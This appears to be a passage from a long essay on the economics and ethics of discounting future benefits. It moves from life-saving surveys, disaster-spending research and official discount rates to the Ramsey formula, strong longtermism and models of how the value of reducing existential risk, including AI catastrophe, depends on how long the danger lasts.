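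A comparison of Anthropic before and after its listing should start before 2026. The company changed its pause commitment nine months before it listed, and by June reporters were writing about its plans to go public. A baseline from the last few months before the listing could therefore include some of the listing's effect. Anthropic itself would have to provide the earlier figures.

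## How voters, governments and philanthropists value later safety

Governments and philanthropists don't need a financial return, so they could pay for the safety work that firms leave undone. In the cancer trials, delay also deterred public funders, though less than it deterred firms. Elected governments also depend on voters, who may care less about lives saved after they die.

### One life now or 44 in a century

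Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. Interviewers described two pollution programmes that cost the same and said the government could afford only one. In one version, one programme would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. The delay and the number of later lives varied between households, so the researchers could estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life now.

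| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The implied discount rate falls as the delay grows. If respondents had applied the five-year rate to a century, they would have valued one life saved now as much as millions saved later. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. With a delay of a century, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. At every delay, about 10% chose the later programme even when it would save fewer people.

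Many respondents had reasons other than pure time preference. In the Washington area, interviewers asked people who had always chosen to save lives now why they had done so. About 31% said that better technology would provide ways to save people later, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. These people may have cared about future lives as much as present ones, but doubted that the programme to save lives later would be needed or would work. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like impatience.

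Parents of children under 18 discounted lives saved 25 or more years in the future more heavily than other people did. Cropper and colleagues suggest this is because parents want to protect their children while they are young, and those children will be adults in 25 years. If so, a high discount rate in this survey can reflect concern for particular people rather than indifference to the future.

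Answers change greatly when the question is asked in other ways. A later survey of 401 people used several versions, and in many of them respondents showed no preference for the present generation over future ones. Some wordings lead people to think about uncertainty, while others discourage it. People also appear more patient when they state how many lives saved later would match a given number saved now than when they choose between two programmes, perhaps because choosing draws more attention to the delay.

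Cropper and colleagues were reassured that the public seemed to agree with the government's practice of discounting future lives. Later results suggest that a different questionnaire could have made the public seem to reject the practice.

Impatience about money is also a poor guide to which policies people want. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* compared two measures of patience. How people divided a budget between earlier and later dates did not predict their views on policy. People's own descriptions of how patient they are did predict support for policies with later benefits, but they also predicted approval of a policy with no clear connection to time, so some respondents may have been giving answers that sounded good.

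### Why binding votes preserved the pool

Survey answers have no financial consequences for respondents, but Hauser, Rand and colleagues used real payoffs in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), an experiment in which players could earn more by leaving nothing for the next group.

Each "generation" was a group of five people who could each take up to 20 units from a shared pool of 100. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another, so a game would last five generations on average. Nobody could gain by leaving units behind, because later groups had no way to repay earlier ones.

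When each player decided alone, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four had survived the first, and no pool was still full by the fourth.

In another 20 games, the players voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived in every generation, and the share of players who chose 10 units or less rose to 88%.

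A simplified calculation separates the two effects of voting. Suppose cooperators always choose 10 units and everyone else chooses 20. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five players cooperate, but with a vote it survives if at least three do.

| Share of players who cooperate | Chance the pool survives without a vote | With a binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

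Letting the majority decide raises the chance of survival from 15% to 81%, even if nobody becomes more generous. The rest of the improvement comes from people who will hold back only if others do. A vote reassures them that nobody will take advantage of their restraint.

The vote has to bind everyone to protect the pool. In a third version of the game, three players had to follow their own median vote and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games, in which 84% of pools survived 15 generations with full voting, but only 1.5% with partial voting. A pledge that covers only some AI developers similarly leaves the others free to continue. Developers that have endorsed a pause only if their main competitors stop too are in a similar position to the players who cooperate conditionally.

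Protecting future generations is easier in the game than in real politics. Players knew exactly how much they could safely take and that taking more would ruin the next group, while voters deciding about a new chemical or a new AI system know neither. Restraint was also harder to sustain when players had to give up more. Even with voting, each cut of 10 percentage points in the amount a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points.

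Hauser and colleagues also found, in data on 128 countries, that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies. This fits the experiment, but democracies differ from other countries in many ways, and adjusting for income, inequality and corruption can't account for all of those differences.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

In elections, voters judge a government on its whole record, including spending they may never have noticed, and usually have no direct choice about the future. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether federal disaster spending in US counties helped the president's party there in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

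Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on its vote share. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The federal government also spent more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election but only 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of the preparedness money before the 2004 election went to firefighting grants introduced with terrorism in mind.

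Preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra $6.7 million spent on preparedness over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by $49.4 million, or about $7.37 saved per dollar spent. The savings continue in later cycles but shrink as flood defences and equipment wear out. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the total is about $15 per dollar.

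The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, so the best unfunded project may return less. But discounting can't explain the neglect, because at 7% interest the return would still be about $11, and the spending would pay for itself even if the savings stopped after one cycle.

Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that voters were not acting out of impatience, despite the word "myopic" in the paper's title. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and they responded similarly to spending in the year before an election and spending over three years. The clearest difference was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared benefits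 such as clearing debris. This may be because people who receive a payment know who sent it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed people for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* and found that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention. Support held up when they told respondents that more spending would mean higher taxes or less money for relief, and respondents favoured candidates who backed prevention over those who backed relief. Their data on ballot measures are more convincing, because a survey question can make an obscure issue seem important. Measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, and in the one case with a prior poll, the vote closely matched it.

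These findings are consistent with the county results if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Voters can read about a proposed flood barrier in a ballot measure, but in a presidential election they would have to learn that the barrier exists, imagine the flood it prevented and credit the right administration. The engineers who got no credit for preventing breakdowns faced the same difficulty.

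Politicians may make the problem worse by misjudging what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. Gilens and colleagues suggest that such politicians see little point in publicising their prevention work. Voters can't reward work they don't hear about, which makes the politicians' belief seem correct.

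If this account is right, telling voters about preparedness should help more than trying to make them patient. This approach may not work for dangers decades away. Supporters of a flood barrier can usually point to a visible site and a recent flood, but people trying to prevent the first catastrophe from a new technology have no earlier example to cite.

### What official rates make of a century

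Civil servants judge many safety rules without asking voters, by comparing costs with discounted benefits. In the United States, they follow the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Circular A-4, whose 2003 version requires agencies to use two discount rates. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that 3% represents how society trades present against future consumption, and 7% represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower rate.

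In 2023 OMB replaced its earlier discount rates with a default of 2% and lower rates for the distant future. The schedule in OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) starts to fall in 2080 and reaches 1.1% by 2164. To derive the schedule, OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates and averaged the present values they produced.

When the right discount rate is uncertain, averaging the present values under each possible rate gives an effective rate that falls as the payoff gets further away. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar due in 100 years is worth 37 cents at 1% and less than a cent at 5%. The average is about 19 cents, which is equivalent to discounting at 1.7%. For a dollar due in 10 years, the same method gives 2.8%. The 100-year rate is closer to 1% because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average at that distance.

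The UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, also uses declining discount rates. Its standard rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, then falls further, reaching 1% after 300 years. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) breaks the 3.5% into 1.5% for time preference and 2% for expected economic growth, which the Ramsey formula combines. For risks to health and life, the Green Book's rate starts at 1.5%.

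Suppose the $10 million safety project from the earlier example saved the expected $100 million a century from now. The last column of the table applies each rule to lives instead of money.

| Rule | Discount rate over the century | Present value of $100 million | Lives in 100 years equal to one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2003, higher rate | 7% | $115,000 | 868 |
| US 2003, lower rate | 3% | $5.2 million | 19 |
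| 2% throughout, for comparison | 2% | $13.8 million | 7.2 |
| US 2023 schedule | 2.0%, falling to 1.6% | $15.2 million | 6.6 |
| UK, standard | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $5.1 million | 20 |
| UK, health and life | 1.5%, falling to about 1.1% | $27.5 million | 3.6 |

Over a century, the project breaks even at a discount rate of about 2.3%. It passes at a constant 2%, under the 2023 US schedule and under the UK health schedule, and fails under the other three rules. The 7% rate discounts later lives far more heavily than the public's stated choices do. It equates one life saved today with 868 saved in a century, while the median respondent in Cropper's surveys asked for 44. The last column overstates the contrast somewhat, because analysts usually assume that people will pay more to avoid a risk as they get richer, which offsets part of the discounting.

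In January 2025 an executive order from the White House (2025) instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 US schedule and bring back the 2003 circular, as part of a drive to cut regulation. Within 15 months, the official value of this distant saving had risen to $15.2 million and dropped back to between $115,000 and $5.2 million, though nothing about the project or its beneficiaries had changed. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), a notice published that March, updated the rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy equipment, but those rates do not apply to regulation, for which the 3% and 7% rates remain.

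Cordes, who reviewed the draft 2023 rates for OMB, raised reasonable objections. He thought the default of 1.7% suggested false precision and relied on years when monetary policy had kept interest rates unusually low. He preferred 3%, at which the century-long project would fail a cost-benefit test, with 2% as a lower alternative and 4% or 5% as an upper one. He also warned that a declining schedule depends heavily on how analysts model uncertainty about future rates. OMB raised the default to 2% in the final version, which addressed only part of his criticism.

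If the saving were only 10 years away, the project would pass easily at a discount rate of either 2% or 7%, so a government that rejected it would need a reason other than discounting, such as doubt that it would work.

### Donors who can wait

Philanthropists don't have to satisfy shareholders or voters, so they are the most likely to fund work that nobody else will. The value of their donation depends on whether someone else would have paid. Suppose the saving from the $10 million project is 50 years away, and a donor who discounts at 2% values it at $37 million today. If there is an 80% chance that a government would pay for the project anyway, the donor's money adds only about $7 million of expected value, less than it costs. If nobody else would pay, it adds the full $37 million. Donors should therefore look for projects that firms reject because they can't charge for the benefits, and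 that governments reject because voters won't notice those benefits.

Grants are often much shorter than the work they support. An 18-year study that depends on three-year grants needs five renewals. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the study has a 59% chance of being completed. Even a patient donor may lose the benefit if staff leave or a new foundation president has other priorities.

Donors also want to see results. The MacArthur Foundation had for years been one of the largest private funders of nuclear security work, but in 2021 it announced it would leave the field after an evaluation found little prospect of achieving its main goal. That may have been a sensible use of limited money. It also shows that donors can struggle to judge work meant to prevent a war, even though they don't have to worry about elections or share prices.

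The best-known large donor in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to give about $40 million over five months. That is a large sum for academic groups and small non-profits, but about 1% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent that year on computing for research and training. The comparison is rough, since much safety research needs no large training run. Still, donors on this scale can fund ideas and people more easily than experiments on the largest models.

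Relying on a few donors has its own dangers. The FTX Future Fund committed more than $100 million in 2022, some of it to AI safety. Despite its stated concern for the long-term future, it closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Another problem could arise if founders and employees of AI companies become the main donors, which the pledges by Anthropic's founders make possible. They could give a lot, but researchers might hesitate to publish findings that would lower the value of their donors' shares.

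### Seats for people not yet born

Donations can't oblige a government or a firm to do anything. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose changes to government. They want research institutes inside government to study long-term trends, and formal assessments of how proposed laws would affect later generations. They also suggest citizens' assemblies whose randomly chosen members would speak for future people and, most ambitiously, a legislative house with the same task.

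The proposals address different obstacles. Research helps politicians who would act if they knew more, and published assessments could show voters work they don't see now. Only the new legislative house could overrule politicians who knowingly ignore a distant harm. But its members would be living people with their own interests, and future people could not dismiss them for doing the job badly. Even honest members might disagree about whether later generations would prefer a cautious government or a richer one.

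Several countries have tried weaker versions. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could demand information and ask for time to examine bills, which in practice could delay them. Parliament did not replace the first commissioner when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and demoted the post to deputy under the general ombudsman from 2012.

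Advisory bodies have lasted longer. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, which mainly studies long-term questions and reports on them. In Wales, a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner. Welsh public bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations, but may reject them if they give reasons.

Four bodies are too few to establish a rule, though it makes sense that a parliament would tolerate advice more readily than delay. It is less clear whether the advice changes decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport that the commissioner had publicly opposed. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited both cost and environmental damage, so the government might have cancelled the road without a commissioner.

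## Whether future welfare should count for less

The UK's standard discount rate allows for both time preference and expected growth. Economists combine the two with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. Most economists accept the claim behind the growth part, that people who will be richer than us need an extra dollar less than we do. Time preference depends on the claim that welfare matters less the later it comes, which Ramsey thought was wrong.

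### The Ramsey formula

Suppose a society wants to make total welfare over time as large as possible. To compare a dollar next year with a dollar today, it needs three numbers:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses its usefulness as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar does about η% less good.
- δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which the society marks down welfare itself.

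Next year's dollar goes to people who are g% richer, so it does about ηg% less good than a dollar today. The society then takes off another δ% because the good comes a year later. The discount rate on money is the sum:

r = δ + ηg

After t years of steady growth at rate g, an extra dollar does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it would today. If people are twice as rich by then, it does half as much good when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2. The markdown on welfare is e^(−δt), and multiplying the two gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the same as discounting at the rate r = δ + ηg.

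The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. Stern's rate was 1.4%, which is 0.1 percentage points above consumption growth of 1.3%, according to Regulation's *A Critique of the Stern Report* (2006). The American economist William Nordhaus used higher values for all three numbers and blamed the review's conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting", as quoted in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). The last column of the table applies each rate to the expected saving from the earlier $10 million safety project, assuming the saving arrives in a century.

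| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $100 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $24.9 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.5 million |
| Nordhaus's δ, Stern's η and g | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $6.3 million |
| Stern's δ, Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $1.8 million |

Only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates come from δ. A planner who agreed with Stern about δ but with Nordhaus about everything else would still reject the project. Nordhaus's rate also falls over time. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives his long-run rate as 4.5%, which matches the formula if growth slows to 1.5%.

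Only one of the formula's two terms, δ, discounts welfare itself. The ηg term applies to money, and a death from cancer is no less bad in a richer century. If a safety project's benefits are lives, and each life counts equally, only δ applies. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, one life today counts as much as 1.1 lives a century from now. At 1.5%, it counts as much as 4.4 lives a century from now, or about 1,700 lives 500 years from now.

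The ηg term can also become negative. If a catastrophe made people poorer each year, a dollar would do more good for them than for us. With δ at zero, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate would be −2%. Safety work that pays off mainly in bad futures should therefore be discounted at a lower rate than the formula gives for steady growth.

### What economists who study discounting recommend

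Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked for long-term discounting values for a public project that would affect later generations, and 185 economists gave figures.

| | Median | Mean | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 1 |
| g | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% |

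These economists largely agree on the overall discount rate but disagree about δ, the rate for discounting future welfare itself. More than three quarters would accept an overall rate of 2%, while 58% would accept Stern's 1.4% and 31% would accept Nordhaus's 4.5%. Their answers on δ ranged from zero to 8%, and 38% chose 0.1% or less.

Most of the economists didn't use the simple formula to reach their recommendation. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own δ, η and g into it, the average result was 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. Only 36 people recommended exactly what the formula gave. One reason to recommend a lower rate is uncertainty about growth, since a cautious society saves more when it might end up poor. The standard correction subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With η at 1 and σ at 3.6%,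 this lowers the rate by only 0.13 percentage points. Some of the economists also mentioned that natural goods may become scarcer and so more valuable.

The survey can't settle whether δ should be zero. Its respondents are experts on discounting, not necessarily on ethics, and their answers depended heavily on how much weight they gave to ethics. Those who would rely entirely on ethical considerations recommended a discount rate about two percentage points lower than those who would rely entirely on market returns.

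### The case against discounting welfare

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and attributed the practice to a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger. The stranger's distance doesn't excuse the shooter, and Parfit thought a long delay before the injury wouldn't either.

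In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that none of the usual reasons for discounting is about time itself. If a later benefit is less likely, a planner should multiply it by its probability. If later people will be richer, the planner should give less weight to an extra dollar for them. But some late benefits are nearly certain and some later people may be poor, so a fixed yearly discount on welfare gets these cases wrong.

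Defenders of a positive δ often appeal to special obligations. Parents may put their children ahead of strangers, so perhaps a generation may put itself and its children ahead of distant generations. This is a good reason to give strangers less weight, but not to keep reducing that weight with each additional year into the future. We have no stronger ties to people living 300 years from now than to people living 400 years from now, yet a δ of 1.5% gives the later group less than a quarter of the earlier group's weight.

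Parfit added that special obligations matter more for giving help than for doing harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not count foreigners' deaths for less when deciding where to test nuclear weapons. Much of the safety work whose benefits come late prevents harm that the firm itself would cause, which is where the argument from special obligations is weakest.

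A second defence is that a zero rate would require people alive today to sacrifice too much. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. In a passage reproduced in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, he calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The sum is so large because Stern's discount rate is only 0.1 percentage points above growth, so each year's damage counts almost as much as the previous year's. A rough calculation using Stern's values gives about 8% of a year's output, the same order of magnitude as Nordhaus's figure.

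But this example depends at least as much on η as on δ. If η rises from 1 to 2 while δ stays at 0.1%, the rough calculation falls from 8% of a year's output to 0.04%. The same is true of saving. In a simple model where savings earn a fixed return R, the best share of income to save is (R − δ) / (ηR). With a 4% return and Stern's values, a society should save an absurd 97.5% of its income. Raising η to 2 lowers this to 49%, and also raising δ to 1.5% lowers it to 31%.

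A society can therefore avoid the worst of these demands by giving more weight to the fact that it is poorer than its descendants, without counting anyone's welfare for less. Parfit argued that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up, we should state it openly. A discount rate does not set such a limit, and it also gives less weight to future harms that we could prevent with little sacrifice.

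The impatience that voters seem to show may be a reason for an elected government not to go far beyond what they will accept, but it doesn't show that they are right to count future welfare for less. It is also hard to decide which of their preferences a government should respect. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. In Cropper's surveys, many people who chose to save lives now were doubtful about the later programme and did not say that later lives mattered less. More basically, people have authority over when they enjoy their own income, but it is much less clear that they have authority over how much a stranger's death counts.

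### Strong longtermism

If later welfare counts in full, the number of people who will live later matters a great deal. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in our most important decisions, the best options are best or nearly best for the far future (from about a century from now), and that most of their benefits come then. They judge an option by the value we can reasonably expect from it, so their view doesn't require anyone to know what will happen.

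The argument compares two ways of spending $100. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and it is hard to do better in the near future. The alternative is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would end or permanently spoil human history. The value of doing so is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of future lives at stake. The smallest estimate in the table, 10^14 lives, assumes 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. The larger estimates allow for some chance that people settle space or computers become conscious.

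| Use of the money | Lives per $100 if 10^14 are at stake | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only AI safety does better than bednets on the smallest estimate, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard data support this.

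They also call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to the argument. If there were 10 billion lives a century for ever and δ were 1.5%, all future lives would count for as much as 67 years' worth of lives today, or about 6.7 billion lives. That is one fifteen-thousandth of the smallest estimate in the table.

### Prediction, long odds and people alive now

Many critics doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of an action centuries ahead. Greaves and MacAskill agree about most actions, but reply that a few conditions, once reached, tend to last. Extinction is the clearest example, and permanent rule by a dictator with advanced AI might be another. If an action makes such a condition less likely, we can know that its effects will last without tracing them year by year.

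Greaves and MacAskill also consider a more worrying comparison. Someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and missed the importance of science. We may be missing something just as large. They answer that this should make us less confident but doesn't make failure as likely as success. That seems right for searching the sky for asteroids, but it is less clear for work that creates new capabilities. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.

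Another objection concerns tiny probabilities. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people would refuse it, and a rule that let them refuse might undermine strong longtermism. However, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who ranks gambles consistently must either accept bets like this one or sometimes pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

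How much this matters depends on who is spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People often take smaller chances seriously. Cyclists, for example, wear helmets against a risk of death of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride. But a $10,000 donation might have only a 1-in-10-billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill think the argument probably survives even at those odds, but they count such small probabilities among the most plausible reasons it could fail.

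Even if most of the value lies in the far future, we may owe more to people alive now. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose the best option if it violates nobody's rights and requires fairly little sacrifice from us. One objection is that a tiny benefit to each of very many people can't outweigh saving one person from death. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we expect people to vote, or to fight in a just war, although one more voter or soldier barely changes anyone else's prospects. They admit that these examples don't involve leaving identifiable people to die, whereas moving money from bednets to AI safety might.

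Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley raise a political version of this objection in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because that argument would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. Greaves and MacAskill reply that rich societies are far from any reasonable limit on sacrifice. This supports spending more today but doesn't establish how much a government should spend, and Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the long term. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether much larger investments would be justified.

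Philosophers also disagree about whether people who never exist lose anything. The view that they lose nothing would leave out most of the value of preventing extinction, but not the value of preventing a future in which very many people live badly.

### Extinction as a reason for discounting

Someone who rejects pure time preference may still have to discount future welfare, because people may not be around to enjoy it. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for this, which implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction per century. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, at one in six over the next 100 years, or about 0.18% a year.

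Growiec and Prettner compare the risk of human extinction with the ordinary risk of dying. Let m be a person's yearly chance of death and M the yearly chance of human extinction. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), because either event would stop them enjoying it. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a population of constant size, multiplies it by (1 − M) alone, because births make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction.

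Suppose m is 1% and both people believe that M is 0.1%. The selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the altruist at 0.1%. If they then learn that M is really 1%, both become more impatient. The selfish person's rate rises to about 2%, and the altruist's rises tenfold, to about 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, except for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

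The exception matters because nobody would pay for a measure they expected to fail. Growiec and Prettner work out how extinction risk affects discount rates, but their model doesn't include a decision about how much to spend on prevention. Suppose people discount at 2% a year for other reasons, and let v be the value of one year and M the annual extinction risk. The whole future is then worth about v / (0.02 + M). Raising M from 0.1% to 1% lowers this from about 48v to 33v, a fall of 30%. But a measure that removes a tenth of this year's risk then removes ten times as much risk as before, so the measure is worth about seven times as much.

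Their conclusion does hold for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk, such as 0.01 percentage points this year. That measure loses 30% of its value when M rises to 1%. The conclusion also holds for long-term investments unrelated to extinction, because nothing offsets the increase in impatience.

### Why a constant danger limits the value of prevention

The longtermist table above counts future lives without asking how likely people are to survive long enough to live them. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that includes this. Let v now be the value of a century of human life, and let h be the hazard rate, the chance of extinction in each century. If both stay the same for ever, the expected value of the future is:

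V = v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v(1 − h) / h

With h at 20%, the future is worth four centuries. With h at 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × h. If we do get through it, we have this century and the whole expected future after it, which is worth v + v(1 − h)/h, or v/h. The gain is therefore:

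f × h × v/h = f × v

The hazard rate cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Let v be the value of one century of human life. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. A higher risk leaves more to prevent now, but it also makes survival worth less, because a later disaster will probably undo the gain.

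A pessimist about risk therefore has no more reason to prevent it than an optimist, and may have less. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.5v when h is 2% but only 0.05v when h is 20%. Growth in the value of later centuries adds only a little value to prevention when risk is high. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v.

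This result greatly reduces the longtermist figures. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If total risk stays at 20% per century and each century has 10 billion lives, the gain is 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. That is a two-thousandth of the lowest AI figure in the table, but still twice the figure for bednets. On these numbers, AI safety would be worth funding even without strong longtermism.

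The same model casts doubt on some claims about lowering total risk over a very long period. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad objects that even a small reduction in total risk requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century. For example, if we raise the chance of surviving a billion years by one in 100 million, that chance must end up at least that high, which requires an average risk of no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century.

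### When the danger falls

The result changes if a measure has lasting effects. If it removes a fraction f of the risk in every century, the gain is:

[f / (1 − f)] × v/h

Permanently halving a 20% risk is worth 5v, ten times as much as halving it for one century. Permanently removing 90% of it is worth 45v. But a measure that lasts only a few centuries gains only a few centuries' worth of value, and few institutions have lasted longer than that. The value of a measure therefore depends heavily on how long its effects last, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to allow for different durations.

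A lasting cut in extinction risk also weakens Growiec and Prettner's paradox. Halving a risk of 20% per century lowers the part of the discount rate due to extinction from about 0.22% to 0.11% a year, which makes all later benefits more valuable, including those of further safety work.

The danger might also fall without a lasting effort. Many people who worry about extinction believe we are living through a "time of perils", which will end once humanity learns to handle its new technologies. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. The table, based on figures in *High risk, low reward*, gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

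| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger were constant, the same measure would be worth 0.1v. A short dangerous period followed by great safety multiplies that value by up to 1,600, but if the period is long, the value falls back to almost nothing because humanity would probably not survive it. A short period also limits how much we should discount future welfare for extinction risk. After two centuries with a 20% risk of extinction in each, welfare has 64% of its full weight, and the weight hardly falls after that.

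Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall this far this soon. New technology created most of the present risk, and later technology will be more powerful. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, and an engineered disease could travel by spaceship. Greater wisdom or international unity would help, but nobody has explained how they could make the world hundreds of times safer. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, which many people in AI safety take seriously.

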